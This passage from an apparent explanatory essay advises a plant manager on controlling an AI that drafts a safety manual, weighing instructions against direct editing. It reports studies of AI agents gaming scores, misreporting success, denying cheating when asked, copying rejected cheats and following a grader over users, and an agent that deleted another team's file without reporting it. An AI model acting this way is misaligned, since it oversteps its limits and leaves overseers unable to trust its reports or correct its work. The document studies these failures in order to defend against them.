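| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
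| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

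A model that rarely cheats can still be bad at its job. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated the least of the 20 models on the tracker, but it was one of the six whose work fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees.

The tracker's figures don't fully separate unwillingness from error either, since the agent that deleted the file may have misjudged whether anyone needed it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) presents a test for one motive, reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model does whatever it believes will earn reward from its grader, the person or program that scores its work in training. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because graders and users usually want the same thing. If a model comes to believe that its grader prefers a certain coding style and starts using that style, it may want the reward, or it may have inferred that the user likes the style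 too.

The researchers therefore trained models on artificial documents which taught them that the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another, to see whose preferences the models would follow. They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run, and the later versions followed the grader's preferences more.

An instruction-following benchmark could easily miss this change, because a reward-seeking model follows instructions whenever it believes the grader rewards that. The experiment doesn't show how common the motive is in commercial models, since this training run included no safety training. The plant manager can't repeat the test on the model they use, because the test requires retraining the model, so they depend on developers and outside testers for such evidence.

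Telling a model not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models this instruction on cybersecurity tasks, and the strictest version reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Asking models afterwards whether they cheated is less useful. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five models it tested, and that most of them would not admit it when asked.

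The problem also occurs in real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 coding sessions, found severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2% of them. At that rate, if the manager used a separate session for each section of the manual, there would be an 87% chance of at least one seriously misleading report. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the research group METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. Of these, 25 involved both exceeding the task and some form of deception. The catalogue does not measure how often such behaviour occurs.

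Rejecting bad work is also less effective when several agents can see one another's results. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty shared record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record. A manager who rejects a section for cheating should therefore remove it from the shared folder and have an agent that never saw it write the replacement.

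### Which decisions instructions secure

The table sorts the manager's decisions by how well an overseer without editing rights can secure them. The ratings are rough judgements and assume a capable current model that is trying to comply.

| Decision | How secure | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and intended readers | Well | The model learns them after it has started to write |
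| Scope, such as which machines to cover | Well | The text departs from the approved outline |
| Structure, such as 100 sections in a set order | Well | The model stops early or skips a section |
| Rejecting a section | Well | Nobody notices the fault |
| Stopping the work | Well | The finished sections keep their faults |
| Tone and reading level | Partly | The whole manual is consistently too hard |
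| Standing rules, such as warnings before steps | Partly | A few of the 100 sections break a rule |
| Exact local content, such as the valve order in section 71 | Poorly | The model makes a plausible guess |
| No changes beyond the request | Poorly | A correction alters something elsewhere |

The manager can still control the manual's purpose, scope and structure, mainly because these affect the whole manual and are easy to check. For example, the manager can see from a list of headings whether a machine is missing. But if the manual lists a pump's valves in the wrong order, the mistake affects a single line, and only someone who knows the pump will recognise it.

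An overseer doesn't need the model's cooperation to reject its output, or to stop it if they have a control that halts the software. A message asking the model to stop is an instruction, so it works only if the model follows it.

Unrequested changes seem to be a common complaint. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, and its classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness. Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about an agent that did only what they asked, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents are overeager. Asking for targeted edits and comparing versions can move this decision from "poorly" to "partly" or better.

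The ratings would differ for other kinds of output. In a codebase, an overseer can use tests to control much of the exact local content. In a novel, tone may matter most, so a novelist who works by instruction alone has less control over what they care about than the plant manager does.

### When to demand the power to edit

The manager should do most of their work before the model writes anything. They can attach the plant's documents and ask the model to list every choice affecting safety that the brief and documents leave open. The model will miss some, but the manager can settle the ones it lists before any section depends on them. They should also choose a model for its record on cheating as well as its skill, and make sure they can halt it without its cooperation.

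An overseer should demand the power to edit when a wrong word or figure could do serious harm and someone on their side knows the right one, because asking the model to make the change only adds a chance of failure. The power needn't cover the whole output. Suppose the manual contains 150 pressure limits, valve sequences and legally fixed warnings, averaging ten words each, for a total of 1,500 words, or 2.5% of the text. At one minute each, an engineer could enter them from the specifications in two and a half hours, whereas rewriting the manual by hand would take 60 hours. If these items are kept in a separate file that the model can read but not change, and ordinary software inserts them into the finished sections, no later revision can alter them.

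The right to edit helps an overseer much less if they don't know what the text should say. A manager who can't tell whether the pressure limit should be 6 bar or 8 has only formal authority over the number, and needs an engineer's advice more than the ability to change it directly. Instructions are usually enough for most of the manual's explanations, where many wordings would do.

Some managers will use a service that doesn't let them make changes directly. They can still dictate a critical sentence to the model, use a text search to confirm that it appears exactly as dictated, and repeat the search after every revision. If they can't do even that but must still answer for every pressure limit, they should refuse to approve the manual.
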